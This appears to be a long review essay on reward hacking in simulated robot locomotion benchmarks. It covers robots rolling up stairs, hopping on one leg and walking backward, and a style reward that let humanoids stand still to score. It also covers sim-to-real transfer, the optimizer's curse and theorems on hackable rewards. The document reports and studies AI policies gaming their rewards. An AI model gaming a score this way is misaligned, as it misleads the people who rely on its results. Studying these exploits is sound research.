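Rolling fits the definition of an exploit fairly well. The researchers describe the task as walking up the stairs, and rolling scored higher because the reward measured only speed. They did not rescore it under a corrected reward, but one might resemble the reward in HumanoidBench's stair task, which multiplies speed by factors for an upright torso and for the height of the head above each foot. That task also ends the episode when the torso tilts past about 84 degrees, which would stop a rolling robot almost immediately. However, no algorithm came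 near the success threshold on that task, so the stricter rules may also have made climbing harder to learn.

The vote is lopsided enough that its small flaws hardly matter, but the 460 answers cover only ten examples of each method's behaviour, because all the students saw the same ten pairs of clips. A different choice of clips might have given a closer result. The question also favoured Puppeteer, since it asked for human-like motion and only Puppeteer had learned from human recordings. Viewers may also call a motion unnatural when it is merely odd, and this study cannot separate the two.

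*Zero-Shot Whole-Body Humanoid Control via Behavioral Foundation Models* (2025) partly addresses this problem by asking people to judge success as well as human-likeness. Raters compared FB-CPR, a controller that takes on new tasks without further training, with policies trained by TD3 on 45 reward tasks and 50 goal-reaching tasks. For human-likeness, they could prefer either clip, both or neither. The paper notes that most of the reward functions are under-specified, so policies can score well whether or not they look human. It concludes that FB-CPR's human-likeness may lower its reward. On the goal-reaching tasks, however, raters judged FB-CPR successful more often than TD3.

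Comparisons like these take little time. If each student watched every clip once, the whole Puppeteer study took about two and a half hours of viewing. Some of what viewers notice can also be measured. On the hurdles, the TD-MPC2 humanoid carried its torso at an average height of 86 centimetres and Puppeteer's at 96, so a simple height measurement would have shown the crouch.

Viewers catch scoring exploits that don't show up in the return, such as rolling or hopping on one leg, but they are much worse at spotting exploits inside the body. Nobody watching a video of the one-legged robot's front flip could have known that its motors were supplying torque no real motor could, and viewers can't see whether two muscles are pulling against each other.

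### Training on human motion

If people prefer motion learned from recordings, designers could build human-likeness into the training. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *SMPLOlympics*, tested several ways of doing this on simulated sports. They argue that without human demonstrations, behaviour in benchmarks often looks erratic and inefficient. Their humanoid runs in Isaac Gym, and they trained it with three methods on track and field events:

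- PPO alone, which rewards only the sport.
- AMP (adversarial motion priors), in which a second network learns to distinguish the policy's motion from human recordings. The policy earns a style reward for fooling it, and this reward has the same weight as the one for the sport.
- PULSE, which first learns a compact code for human movements from a large collection of recordings. The policy then chooses codes instead of joint targets, so most of what it can do already looks human.

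| Event (world record) | PPO alone | AMP | PULSE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long jump (8.95 m) | 19.42 m, 54% success | 0% success | 5.11 m, 100% success |
| High jump over a 1.5 m bar (2.45 m) | 4.11 m, 100% success | 0% success | 1.98 m, 100% success |
| 110 m hurdles (12.8 s) | 11.22 s, 58% success | 0% success | 17.76 s, 100% success |
| Javelin (104.8 m) | 44.5 m, 100% success | 2.03 m, 0.3% success | 9.63 m, 100% success |

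PPO's humanoid jumped more than twice as far as any person has. Luo and colleagues call its motion unnatural and say it bounced energetically over the hurdles, but they don't describe the jumping techniques in enough detail to tell what made them work. Strength probably contributed, because every joint, even the wrists and neck, could exert up to 500 newton-metres. The PULSE humanoid had the same limit and jumped only 5.11 metres, so the extra strength allowed record distances but didn't guarantee them.

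These jumps are best explained by a missing constraint. The researchers wanted behaviour that was both human-like and good at the sport, but PPO produced behaviour that was only good at the sport. Although a 19-metre jump still counts as a jump, they did not test how far the same policy would jump with human-like limits on its joints.

AMP's failures came from its style reward, which is given for human-like motion. In the long jump, the humanoid often walked slowly to the line and never leapt. In the hurdles, it stopped before the first hurdle. Luo and colleagues explain that when a task is too hard, the policy collects the style reward with some simple motion, such as standing still. If the style and task rewards have the same range, a humanoid that stands convincingly can earn up to half the maximum without attempting the sport, so the style reward works like an oversized survival bonus.

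In tennis, AMP's humanoid averaged 3.95 hits against PPO's 2.76, but its shots landed an average of 5.3 metres from the target, against 1.92 for PPO. Longer rallies earned more style reward, so the policy neglected its aim. It also moved unnaturally when hitting the ball and returned to natural motion between shots, when it had little else to do. On penalty kicks, adding AMP to PULSE cut the success rate from 76.6% to 27.5%. The motion recordings included running and dribbling, which were easier to imitate than a kick.

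These are exploits of the training reward, since most of them scored nothing on the sport's own measure. A benchmark that counted only tennis hits would have ranked AMP first.

PULSE avoided this problem because it limits what the policy can do and gives no reward for style. Its high jumper went over the bar backwards, as Dick Fosbury did, without any reward for the technique. The researchers think it may have drawn on recordings of breakdancing. However, its javelin throws went less than a quarter as far as PPO's. The recordings PULSE learned from had no specialised throws or jumps, and a policy confined to known human movements would have trouble finding a technique that nobody had recorded.

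### Running the policy in another simulator

Running a policy in a second physics engine can reveal exploits that depend on errors in the first. In *Humanoid-Gym*, Gu, Wang and Chen (2024) built this test into their training software. They train a humanoid policy in Isaac Gym, run it in MuJoCo on flat and uneven ground, and then run it on a real robot without further training. They used two RobotEra robots, 1.2 and 1.65 metres tall.

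The reward leaves less room for odd gaits than HumanoidBench's does. It includes a schedule for when each foot should be on the ground and a rhythmic reference motion for the hips, knees and ankles. The weights of the positive terms add up to 6.9, with 1.0 for matching the foot schedule and 1.5 for matching the reference motion, so about 36% of the available reward depends directly on the gait. Following the commanded linear velocity has a weight of only 1.2. The foot term is all or nothing, so a robot that hopped on one leg would lose it whenever the schedule called for the other foot or for both. However, the policy also has less freedom to discover a better gait than the one the designers specified.

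Gu and colleagues also adjusted MuJoCo to behave like their robot. When a leg followed the same smooth swinging command in simulation and in reality, the joint positions nearly matched. During five seconds of walking at half a metre per second, MuJoCo also matched the angles and speeds of a real knee and ankle more closely than Isaac Gym did. This makes MuJoCo a better stand-in for that robot, at least for leg motion, though these comparisons do not check whether the contact forces are right.

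The paper reports that its policies crossed both kinds of ground in MuJoCo and walked on both robots. It gives no failure rates and no example of a policy that walked in Isaac Gym and fell in MuJoCo, so it shows that a policy can pass the test but not how often the test catches a bad one. During training, the researchers varied floor friction between 0.1 and 2.0, added or removed up to 5 kilograms of load, and delayed the signals by up to 10 milliseconds. This variation gives a policy fewer chances to rely on one exact setting, which may be why theirs passed.

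The second engine did cause trouble in *Towards Effective Sim-to-Real Policy Transfer via Sim-to-Sim Transfer on Quadruped Robots*, a self-published student-style report from a group that used computers at the University of Colorado Boulder. It describes an ANYmal that learned to walk on flat ground in Isaac Lab in about 11 minutes. When the researchers ran the policy in MuJoCo, the robot became badly unstable. They made it walk by changing two things. They raised the stiffness $K_p$ of the joint controller from 40 to 100, and they smoothed the policy's commands with

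$$a_t = 0.2\,\pi(s_t) + 0.8\,a_{t-1}$$

where $\pi(s_t)$ is the policy's latest command and $a_{t-1}$ the previous smoothed one. At 50 commands a second, a sudden change in the policy's output takes about a fifth of a second to come through at 90% strength.

With these changes the robot walked for 25 seconds with a similar gait in both engines. The timing of its footsteps matched well, but its position drifted and typically differed by over 40 centimetres in each horizontal direction. The forces differed more. The right front foot regularly pressed on the ground with up to 400 newtons in Isaac Lab and up to 275 in MuJoCo. The hip joints that swing the legs forward and back had the largest angle errors.

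The report suggests, but does not test, that a policy may exploit slight give in the joints of PhysX, the engine behind Isaac Lab, and then fail in MuJoCo, where joints cannot separate. The same policy walked in MuJoCo once the controller was stiffer and the commands smoother, which is some evidence against this explanation. A gait that needed PhysX's errors should not have worked in MuJoCo so easily. More likely, the original policy was sensitive to how the engines turn commands into motion, although it's hard to be sure because two settings changed at once.

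### Exploit or ordinary sensitivity?

A policy that falls in the second engine may have exploited an error in the first, or it may just be brittle. To tell which, researchers can make a harmless change in the first engine, such as to the robot's mass or motor delay, about as large as the difference between the engines. If the policy falls there too, it is brittle. An exploit is more plausible if the policy survives those changes and fails only when the contact rules change.

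Training in MuJoCo and testing in Isaac Lab also helps. If policies from either engine fail in the other about equally often, the engines just differ. If MuJoCo policies work in Isaac Lab but Isaac Lab policies fail in MuJoCo, Isaac Lab may allow something MuJoCo does not. This is not proof, because one engine could be more forgiving without its policies exploiting that.

The best evidence of an exploit is a specific mechanism, like the missing motor torque in Kang and colleagues' front flip. For a walking policy, researchers could look for an impossible force or a foot deep inside the floor just before each stride, correct only that error, and see whether the score drops. The quadruped report compares forces and joint angles in detail but does not include this kind of test.

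Testing in a second simulator takes little work beyond matching the robot models, and researchers can run thousands of tests without breaking anything. However, it will not catch an exploit that both engines allow. For example, a robot that steps on the edge of a gap with a fifth of its foot may do equally well in any engine with perfectly sharp, rigid edges. A second simulator also will not catch an exploit of the score, because the backward walker would walk backward in MuJoCo too and earn the same reward.

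### Running the policy on a robot

A real robot is the strictest test of whether a policy depended on simulator errors, because its physics is right by definition. Recent papers mostly report successes. *Booster Gym* (2025) presents a complete set of tools for training a humanoid in simulation and running the policy on a real one without further training. Seo and colleagues ran a FastTD3 policy on the Booster T1 and believe this was the first documented deployment of an off-policy algorithm on a full-size humanoid. That policy was trained in MuJoCo Playground, so the result does not show that policies that score high on HumanoidBench would work on a robot.

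Policies trained on the H1 with hands could not be tried on a real robot because no matching robot exists yet. To make the H1 look more human, Sferrazza and colleagues removed the bulky forearms from its Shadow Hands, which are commercial robot hands. They concede that this model is not currently realistic, but expect the industry to develop slimmer hands. The version without hands is closer to an existing robot, but they leave a deeper study of transfer to real robots for later work.

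The failures of 2025 and 2026 had different causes. Only the failure of the G1 that Zhu and colleagues trained without an edge penalty is a well-supported exploit. They attribute its falls at the deep gap to simplified contact. BRUCE, whose feet bounced on hard ground, probably met conditions it had not trained for. The abrupt arm movements of Seo and colleagues' G1 were already visible in simulation.

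The cause of a failure on a real robot is therefore as uncertain as the cause of a failure in a second simulator, and it is harder to investigate because researchers cannot switch off one part of the real physics. They can only compare policies on the same robot, as Zhu and colleagues did with and without their penalty.

Hardware tests also use few trials. Zhu and colleagues ran ten per terrain, and a robot that fails a quarter of the time has about a 1 in 18 chance of passing all ten. More trials take time and can damage the robot. The flipping robot's ankle gear broke on its second landing. Simulation makes many more trials practical, so it can find rare failures that careful hardware tests would probably miss, provided it models the relevant physics correctly.

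A policy can also exploit the score and still work on a real robot. Walking backward is physically possible, and a sturdy enough robot might manage it. If the reward depended only on moving at 1 metre per second in a fixed direction, a real robot could get full marks by walking backward. Someone would still have to watch it to recognise that this wasn't the intended behaviour.

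## Can patching make a benchmark proof against exploits?

Designers who notice an exploit usually patch it by changing the reward, the physics or the rules. The table lists ten such changes from the contests and robot studies. A few closed a weakness before anyone had reported a policy that exploited it.

| Weakness | Patch | What agents did next | New exploit documented? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat skeleton swung its hips too far, and effort was free (2017 contest) | Sideways hip movement and an effort penalty, with a new task of following commands | Hopped on one leg or walked backward for nearly full marks | Yes, the hopper |
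| Effort almost free, standing still well paid (2018 contest) | Much larger effort penalty, speed averaged over each footstep, bonuses for reaching locations | The winner walked fairly naturally; the next two teams often side-stepped | Unclear |
| One leg could pass through the other | Training penalty for crossed legs | Stopped crossing its legs | No |
| Falling early to escape penalties | Negative totals raised to zero | Nothing reported, though bunching the penalties together would pay | No, only inferred |
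| Feet placed on the edges of gaps and stairs | Penalty for contact near an edge | Stepped further in and fell less on the real robot | No |
| Penalties that a large reward can outweigh | Rule violations cut off future reward | Stopped in front of sideways stairs | Probably a local optimum |
| Speed reward that allowed a robot to drag its hip and three feet | Factors for height, posture, joint limits and smoothness | Ran upright, in simulation and on the real robot | No |
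| Simulated motor too strong at high speed | Torque limit that falls with speed | Flipped on the real robot, then broke an ankle gear on landing | Partly: simulated gears never break |
| Unnatural motion in simulated sports | Style reward for human-like motion | Stood still or strolled to collect the style reward | Yes, of the training reward |
| Fixed test conditions (2025 muscle contest) | Varied, unseen conditions in the final phase | Winners' success fell from 100% to 64% and 32% | No |

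New exploits appeared after three of the ten patches, if the broken gear counts. Only one of these patches, the style reward, created the loophole that was exploited. The hopper's exploit came more from the new task's slow speeds than from the effort penalty, and the gear had been missing from the simulation all along. A "no" in the last column means only that nobody reported an exploit. The teams checked whether their patches fixed the known faults, but few looked for new exploits.

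The table can't show whether enough patches would eventually finish the job. The argument that they would not has four premises:

1. A score measures only some features of good movement.
2. Strong optimization finds behaviour that does well on those features and badly on the rest.
3. A patch covers only the exploits that someone has already seen.
4. Greater realism adds new features for a policy to use.

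If all four hold, every patched benchmark still contains exploits for a better algorithm to find, and its more realistic successor contains others.

### What a score leaves out

Scores are clearly incomplete. The 2018 contest did not score which way the skeleton faced, and HumanoidBench does not score whether both legs do their share of the work. An incomplete score can still rank movements correctly.

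*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen for an owner who values the rooms equally. If the robot earns a point each for the attic and the bedroom and nothing for the kitchen, a plan that earns more points never leaves the owner worse off. If it earns a point only for the attic, cleaning just the attic scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms, even though the owner would prefer the two rooms. Roughly, a score can safely omit details as long as together they do not outweigh any single detail it includes. The 2018 contest gave muscle effort a small weight and omitted facing forward and using both legs, which anyone who wants natural walking would probably care about more.

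Physics can also make up for a missing reward term, as it did for the simulated sprinters and for Fu and colleagues' energy-saving robot. The same omission does more harm where many gaits work, as at the slow speeds of the 2018 contest.

The terms that a designer includes can also mislead. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) analyses scores that reward a step toward a goal as well as the goal itself. In its example, an agent can wait at an intermediate state, where its true reward is −1 a step, or go on to a goal worth a large reward $M$, after which it must spend a long time in a state worth nothing. If $M$ is 100, the delay is 1,000 steps, and the designer's score gives 5 points a step at the intermediate state, then going for the goal averages only about 0.1 a step. The agent therefore waits, even though its true reward for waiting is negative. A survival bonus has a similar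 structure, because it rewards staying upright, which is a means of walking.

### Why the best simulated score is too high

Training tries a great many policies and keeps the ones with the highest simulated scores. This selection inflates the winning score even if the simulator is right on average. Let $V_i$ be the true value of candidate policy $i$, meaning the score it would earn under correct physics, and let its simulated value be

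$$S_i = V_i + e_i, \qquad \mathbb{E}[e_i] = 0$$

However the errors $e_i$ fall, the highest simulated value is at least as high as that of any particular candidate:

$$\max_j S_j \ge S_i$$

Taking expected values on both sides gives

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\max_j S_j\right] \ge \mathbb{E}[S_i] = V_i$$

This holds for every candidate, including the one with the highest true value, so

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\max_j S_j\right] \ge \max_i V_i$$

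The two sides are equal only if the truly best candidate always comes out on top, whatever the errors.

The bias can be large even when the simulator does not favour any candidate. Suppose all candidates have a true value of 0 and their errors are independent draws from a standard normal distribution. The expected highest simulated value is then about 0.56 with 2 candidates, 1.54 with 10 and 3.24 with 1,000.

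Real candidates differ in true value, which makes the problem smaller. If true values and errors are both normal and independent, with variances $\sigma_V^2$ and $\sigma_e^2$, the part of the winner's lead over the average that comes from error is, in expectation,

$$\frac{\sigma_e^2}{\sigma_V^2 + \sigma_e^2}$$

If the errors are spread as widely as the true values, half of the lead comes from error. If they are spread a tenth as widely, only about 1% does. The bias therefore matters most when the candidates are nearly tied, as the top gaits were in 2018.

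This effect is known as the optimizer's curse, a name that *Optimizer's Information Criterion* (2023) credits to Smith and Winkler in 2006. It also occurs inside learning algorithms. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, describes an agent that can stop and get nothing or enter a state with many actions, each with a reward that averages −0.1 and has a standard deviation of 1. Stopping is better, but if the agent has tried ten of those actions once each, the best of them will look worth about 1.44 on average. TD3 reduces this error by keeping two critics and using the lower of their estimates.

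Muratore, Gienger and Peters (2019), in *Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning*, brought the idea to robots trained in simulation. They treat the physical settings $\xi$, such as masses and friction, as random, and train a policy with parameters $\theta$ on $n$ sampled settings. They define the simulation optimization bias as

$$b = \mathbb{E}_\xi\left[\max_\theta \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n J(\theta, \xi_i)\right] - \max_\theta \mathbb{E}_\xi\left[J(\theta, \xi)\right] \ge 0$$

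where $J(\theta,\xi)$ is the policy's expected return under settings $\xi$. The inequality follows from Jensen's inequality, which generalises the argument above. They also prove that the expected best score on the sampled settings never rises as $n$ grows, so sampling more settings cannot make the bias worse. Their algorithm estimates how far a policy has overfitted to its sampled settings and uses the estimate to decide when to stop training. They tested it on two balancing machines, a plate that balances a ball and a cart that balances a pole, and not on a legged robot.

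The winners of the 2019 muscle contest used a related precaution. According to Song and colleagues, they trained their policy partly on imaginary experience generated by learned models of the simulator. A policy can exploit the mistakes of such a model, so the team fitted several models and trained the policy to maximise a deliberately low estimate of its value. The policy then gained less from exploiting a mistake that appeared in only one model.

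The derivation is a limited argument against patching. It shows that the winning score is too high, but the winner may still be the best policy available. It also treats simulator errors as noise, whereas the documented exploits rely on systematic errors. For example, a simulated stair edge supports a badly placed foot every time, so a policy can rely on the edge once the search finds it.

In experiments, stronger search sometimes finds such flaws. Skalse and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Pan and colleagues, who wrote imperfect rewards for nine settings and saw reward hacking in five. In some cases the true reward rose with the imperfect one, then suddenly collapsed later in training. They also cite a simulated cheetah from the early locomotion tasks that learned to cartwheel and scored so highly that it broke the simulator. But more capable algorithms gave the simulated sprinters longer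 strides, and a better-tuned SAC stopped a four-legged robot from holding one leg in the air. The second premise is therefore safer if it says that stronger search "can find" flaws instead of "finds" them.

### Two sets of theorems

Skalse and colleagues call two rewards hackable if there are policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ such that

$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi')$$

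In words, moving from one policy to the other improves the score but makes the true value worse. They prove that, over all policies that choose actions at random according to the current state, two rewards are unhackable only if both rank every policy identically or one of them gives every policy the same value.

The reason is easiest to see for policies that can also remember the past. Suppose one policy is best under both rewards and another is worst under both. A hopper's benchmark score lies 90% of the way from the worst score to the best, but its true value lies only 30% of the way. A third policy randomly chooses at the start of each episode whether to run the best policy, with probability 0.6, or the worst. On average, it lies 60% of the way from worst to best under both rewards, so the hopper ranks above it on the benchmark despite having a lower true value. Whenever a policy's relative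 position differs between the two rewards, some mixture of the best and worst policies lies between those positions and produces the same reversal.

A policy without memory cannot toss the coin once and keep following the result, so Skalse and colleagues prove that case separately. Their proof relies on return being a weighted sum of how often the policy takes each action in each state. The result still holds if one considers only nearly optimal policies, or only nearly deterministic ones.

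The theorem assumes finitely many states and actions, and rewards that depend only on the current state and action. Robots have continuous positions and motor commands, although a computer rounds them to finitely many values. Rewards such as foot air time depend on the past, but a designer can add a timer to the state. The theorem also assumes a set of policies that allows small changes in every direction, which fits less well because a neural network of fixed size probably covers only a thin slice of the possible policies. For thin slices, Skalse and colleagues give one example where a useful unhackable reward exists and one where none does.

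If a list of policies is finite and at least two of them behave differently, there is always a non-trivial unhackable reward that is not just a copy of the true ranking. But a benchmark designer doesn't know in advance which policies other people will train.

Even where it applies, the theorem proves only that the score ranks some pair of policies in the wrong order. The pair may differ by a fraction of a point, or include a coin-tossing policy that nobody would train. Skalse and colleagues call their definition arguably too strict, and stress that a hackable reward is far from certain to be hacked. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) proposes a looser standard. It requires a score to correlate with the true reward on the states and actions that a trusted base policy visits, and sets the threshold for hacking relative to that policy. For a walking benchmark, the base policy might imitate human walking.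 The correlation would then barely reflect how the score treats hopping, because the base policy hardly ever hops.

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a designer who cares about $L$ attributes of the world and an agent whose objective includes only $J$ of them. More of each attribute is always better, but all of them are subject to a shared limit, so increasing one eventually means reducing another. The paper proves that if the agent's optimization settles at some state, every omitted attribute ends up at its lowest possible value. If one were any higher, the agent could lower it slightly, use what this freed to increase an included attribute, and score higher.

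They illustrate the model with a system that recommends content. The designer values advertising revenue, engagement quality, diversity and community well-being equally, and the squares of the four amounts can total at most 100. The best outcome is 5 of each, for a total of 20. An agent that maximises only revenue plus engagement gets about 7.1 of each and none of the other two, for a total of 14.1. Their main theorem shows that the outcome can be far worse, with the designer's utility eventually falling below any given level, if an attribute left out of the agent's objective can fall low enough and if moving far in any direction is either impossible or undesirable.

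The model suits open-ended scores best. A long jumper can always score more by jumping further, and the score doesn't depend on whether the motion is human-like, which is roughly how PPO's humanoid came to jump 19 metres. The model fits commanded-speed tasks badly, because once the body matches the commanded speed, the agent gains nothing by sacrificing anything else. Natural walking was worth almost no points to the backward walker of 2018, so the walker did not give it up for a higher score. The theorem also assumes that the agent optimizes completely, but algorithms such as PPO often get stuck. In addition, a rule that ends the episode after a fall limits how bad a gait can become.

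### Patching what someone has seen

The crossed-legs penalty and the edge penalty both came after somebody saw a policy misbehave, which fits the third premise. But some patches prevent much more than the behaviour that prompted them. A correct torque curve blocks every movement that needs more torque than the motor has, including movements nobody has thought of, and an energy penalty discourages many kinds of waste. The premise fits penalties on a single posture best and corrections to the physics least.

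Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also make the best theoretical case for patching. In their model, the designer replaces the agent's objective at regular intervals, each time naming the $J$ attributes with the greatest sensitivity, which is the utility gained per unit of the shared limit. The agent must also be efficient, meaning it lowers an unmentioned attribute only to gain more of a mentioned one, and the world must not change much between updates. Under these conditions, every round improves the designer's utility until the most valuable attributes are all equally sensitive.

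A stronger version converges on the best possible state if the agent leaves unmentioned attributes untouched and the designer names the most and the least sensitive attribute in each round. Without efficiency, the only safe choice in the worst case is to switch the agent off immediately.

A yearly contest is far from meeting these conditions. Wang and colleagues report that the winning soccer policy of 2025 took about 14 days to train and the winning table tennis policy 51 hours, so agents can fully optimize a score long before its designers revise it. The designers also have to know how much they value every attribute at the current state, including ones that a video doesn't show, such as muscles pulling against each other.

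A single laboratory comes closer, because it can train a robot in minutes, watch the result, change the reward and train again. But retraining from scratch searches the whole range of gaits again, while the proof covers only small moves from the current state. The Baidu team slowed its runner down in stages, keeping each change small. Its success fits the proof, although the team changed the target speed and not a set of attributes.

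### Does realism add loopholes?

Three examples support the fourth premise. The move to three dimensions in 2018 made walking sideways possible, extra muscles can pull against each other, and HumanoidBench's realistic hands dominate its effort factor.

All of these upgrades added parts or freedom to the body. Correcting an error instead removes something a policy could have used. A perfect simulator would have no physics exploits, although a badly written score would still be exploitable. Many upgrades both add and remove things a policy could use. The muscle models in MyoSuite brought more muscles and fuller contact, but also tendons that cannot stretch. Whether a new version is easier to exploit therefore depends on what the designers changed.

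Together, the four premises support the conclusion that designers cannot certify a benchmark as exploit-proof by fixing every exploit found so far. It does not follow that each patch will produce another exploit, and several patches in the table seem to have worked without producing one.

### Training on many simulators at once

Domain randomization is a patch against unidentified errors, because it stops a policy from depending on one exact setting. *Robot Learning from Randomized Simulations* (2021), a review, notes that long before the current methods became popular, the roboticist Brooks addressed the underlying worry that learning methods overfit to effects found only in simulation.

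Randomization can help by reducing the optimization bias. If each simulator adds an independent error with a standard deviation of 1, the error of the average over 100 simulators has a standard deviation of 0.1. The expected advantage of the luckiest of 1,000 equally good policies then falls from 3.24 to about 0.32. But averaging cannot remove an error that all 100 simulators share, such as perfectly sharp stair edges or legs that pass through each other. It also doesn't change what the score measures, so it did not stop Rudin and colleagues' policies from dragging a leg.

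Chen, Hu and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer*, prove bounds on the gap between the policy that domain randomization produces and the best policy for the real world, over a task of $H$ steps. The worst possible gap is $H$. With a finite set of clearly different simulators, the gap grows no faster than $\log^3 H$. In their harder settings it grows roughly as $\sqrt{H}$. In each case the gap per step shrinks toward zero as the task gets longer. The policy needs memory to achieve this, because it must work out from its first steps which world it is in and adapt.

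The guarantee rests on assumptions that often fail for walking robots. First, one of the simulators must match the real world. If they all lack a realistic torque curve, none of them matches it, however widely friction and mass vary. Second, the agent must be able to get from any state to any other within a limited expected time. A robot that falls and cannot get up violates this assumption. Chen and colleagues show that without it the gap can grow in proportion to $H$, which makes the guarantee worthless. Finally, the proof assumes that training finds the best policy for the whole range of simulators.

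Later theory has narrowed some of these problems. *Statistical Guarantees for Offline Domain Randomization* (2025) points out that the earlier bound grows as $N^3 \log N$, where $N$ is the number of candidate simulators, so doubling $N$ makes the bound more than eight times as large. It studies a method that uses recorded data from the real system to concentrate the random settings on plausible physics. According to *Learning When to Stop* (2026), this work proved that the method is statistically consistent, which means roughly that the fitted settings approach the true ones as the data grow. This helps only if some setting of the simulator can represent the true physics.

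*Zero-shot Transfer of Reinforcement Learning Control Policies for the Swing-Up and Stabilization* (2026) states that, as far as is known, every bound of this kind requires a finite set of actions, but most robot controllers choose from a continuous range. *SPiDR* (2025) shows that a policy that respects its safety limits on average across randomized simulators is not guaranteed to respect them in the real world. It instead derives a pessimistic upper bound on the real cost. For legged robots, the case for randomization therefore rests mainly on how well it has worked in practice.

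### Human motion as a fence

Skalse and colleagues conclude that preventing reward hacking requires limiting either the set of possible policies or the amount of optimization. Human motion data can limit the set of policies, as it did for PULSE's simulated athletes. The winning soccer policy of 2025 also started from human movement, and Wang and colleagues report that 1.8 hours of recordings were enough.

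How designers use motion recordings matters more than whether they use them. AMP's humanoids collected a style reward by standing still, but a policy confined to recorded kinds of movement has no such reward to collect. It may still exploit the benchmark with human-like movement, such as walking normally in the wrong direction, but it cannot easily bounce over hurdles or roll up a staircase.

Restrictions that block exploits also rule out better solutions, such as longer javelin throws. Wang and colleagues similarly note that teams that grouped muscles or controlled joints learned more easily but could not freely discover new muscle combinations. People who use a benchmark to predict human movement will readily accept this limit, but those who hope to discover a new technique may not.

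### Hidden conditions and extra measures

Contest organisers can also hide the test conditions. In the final round of 2018, Kidziński and colleagues had teams submit their controllers in sealed software packages, so that nobody could learn the details of the test environment by interacting with it. In the 2025 muscle contest, seven table tennis teams scored above 90% under fixed conditions, but none came near that once the conditions varied. Hidden conditions expose policies that work only in one situation, but they don't fix a score that doesn't depend on gait. The backward walker still finished second in the hidden test of 2018.

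Repeated entries can bring the optimization bias back. Most of the top ten teams of 2018 made ten entries. Suppose a team had entered the one-legged hopper ten times unchanged and the leaderboard had kept its best result. The hopper's score had a standard deviation of 15.1 between runs, so the average of ten runs has a standard deviation of about 4.8. The best of ten such averages would be about 7 points too high, which is more than the 3 points between second and third place. There is no sign that this happened, because the NNAISENSE team's official score of 9,950 was slightly below its backward walker's average in the team's own tests.

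Using several measures leaves fewer ways to cheat, since a policy has to score well on all of them. If the designer adds the measures together, the sum is a single reward again, and the theorem on hackable rewards applies to it. Ranking by one measure and breaking ties with another avoids this but can leave no winner. Suppose three teams in the 2025 contest, which broke ties on effort, had success rates of 64%, 57% and 50%, and the less successful teams used less effort. If a gap of less than ten percentage points counts as a tie, the 57% team beats the 64% team on effort, the 50% team beats the 57% team on effort, and the 64% team beats the 50% team on success. The top three table tennis teams had success rates too close together for this to happen.

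A measure that nobody trains on is more useful. Measuring how much of the foot was on solid ground exposed the policies that stepped on edges, and watching the motion exposed the humanoid that rolled up the stairs. Such a measure stays useful only if it is kept out of the reward.

### Policies that walk on real robots

Many policies trained in simulation with imperfect rewards walk on real robots, including ANYmal and the Booster T1, so a reward does not have to be exploit-proof to produce a good policy. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that reward hacking has usually been avoidable in practice, with some care. They recommend using an imperfect reward to learn a policy in a safe, controlled setting and then validating the policy before anyone relies on it, as is done when a policy is trained in simulation and tested on the robot.

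These successes are weaker evidence about benchmarks, because the teams behind them watched their robots, changed weights and penalties, and published what finally worked. A public benchmark's scoring stays fixed while other people train on it with algorithms its designers never tried, and most of them report only the return. For example, FastTD3 produced a policy that made the Unitree G1 flail its arms, which the learning curves alone would not have revealed.
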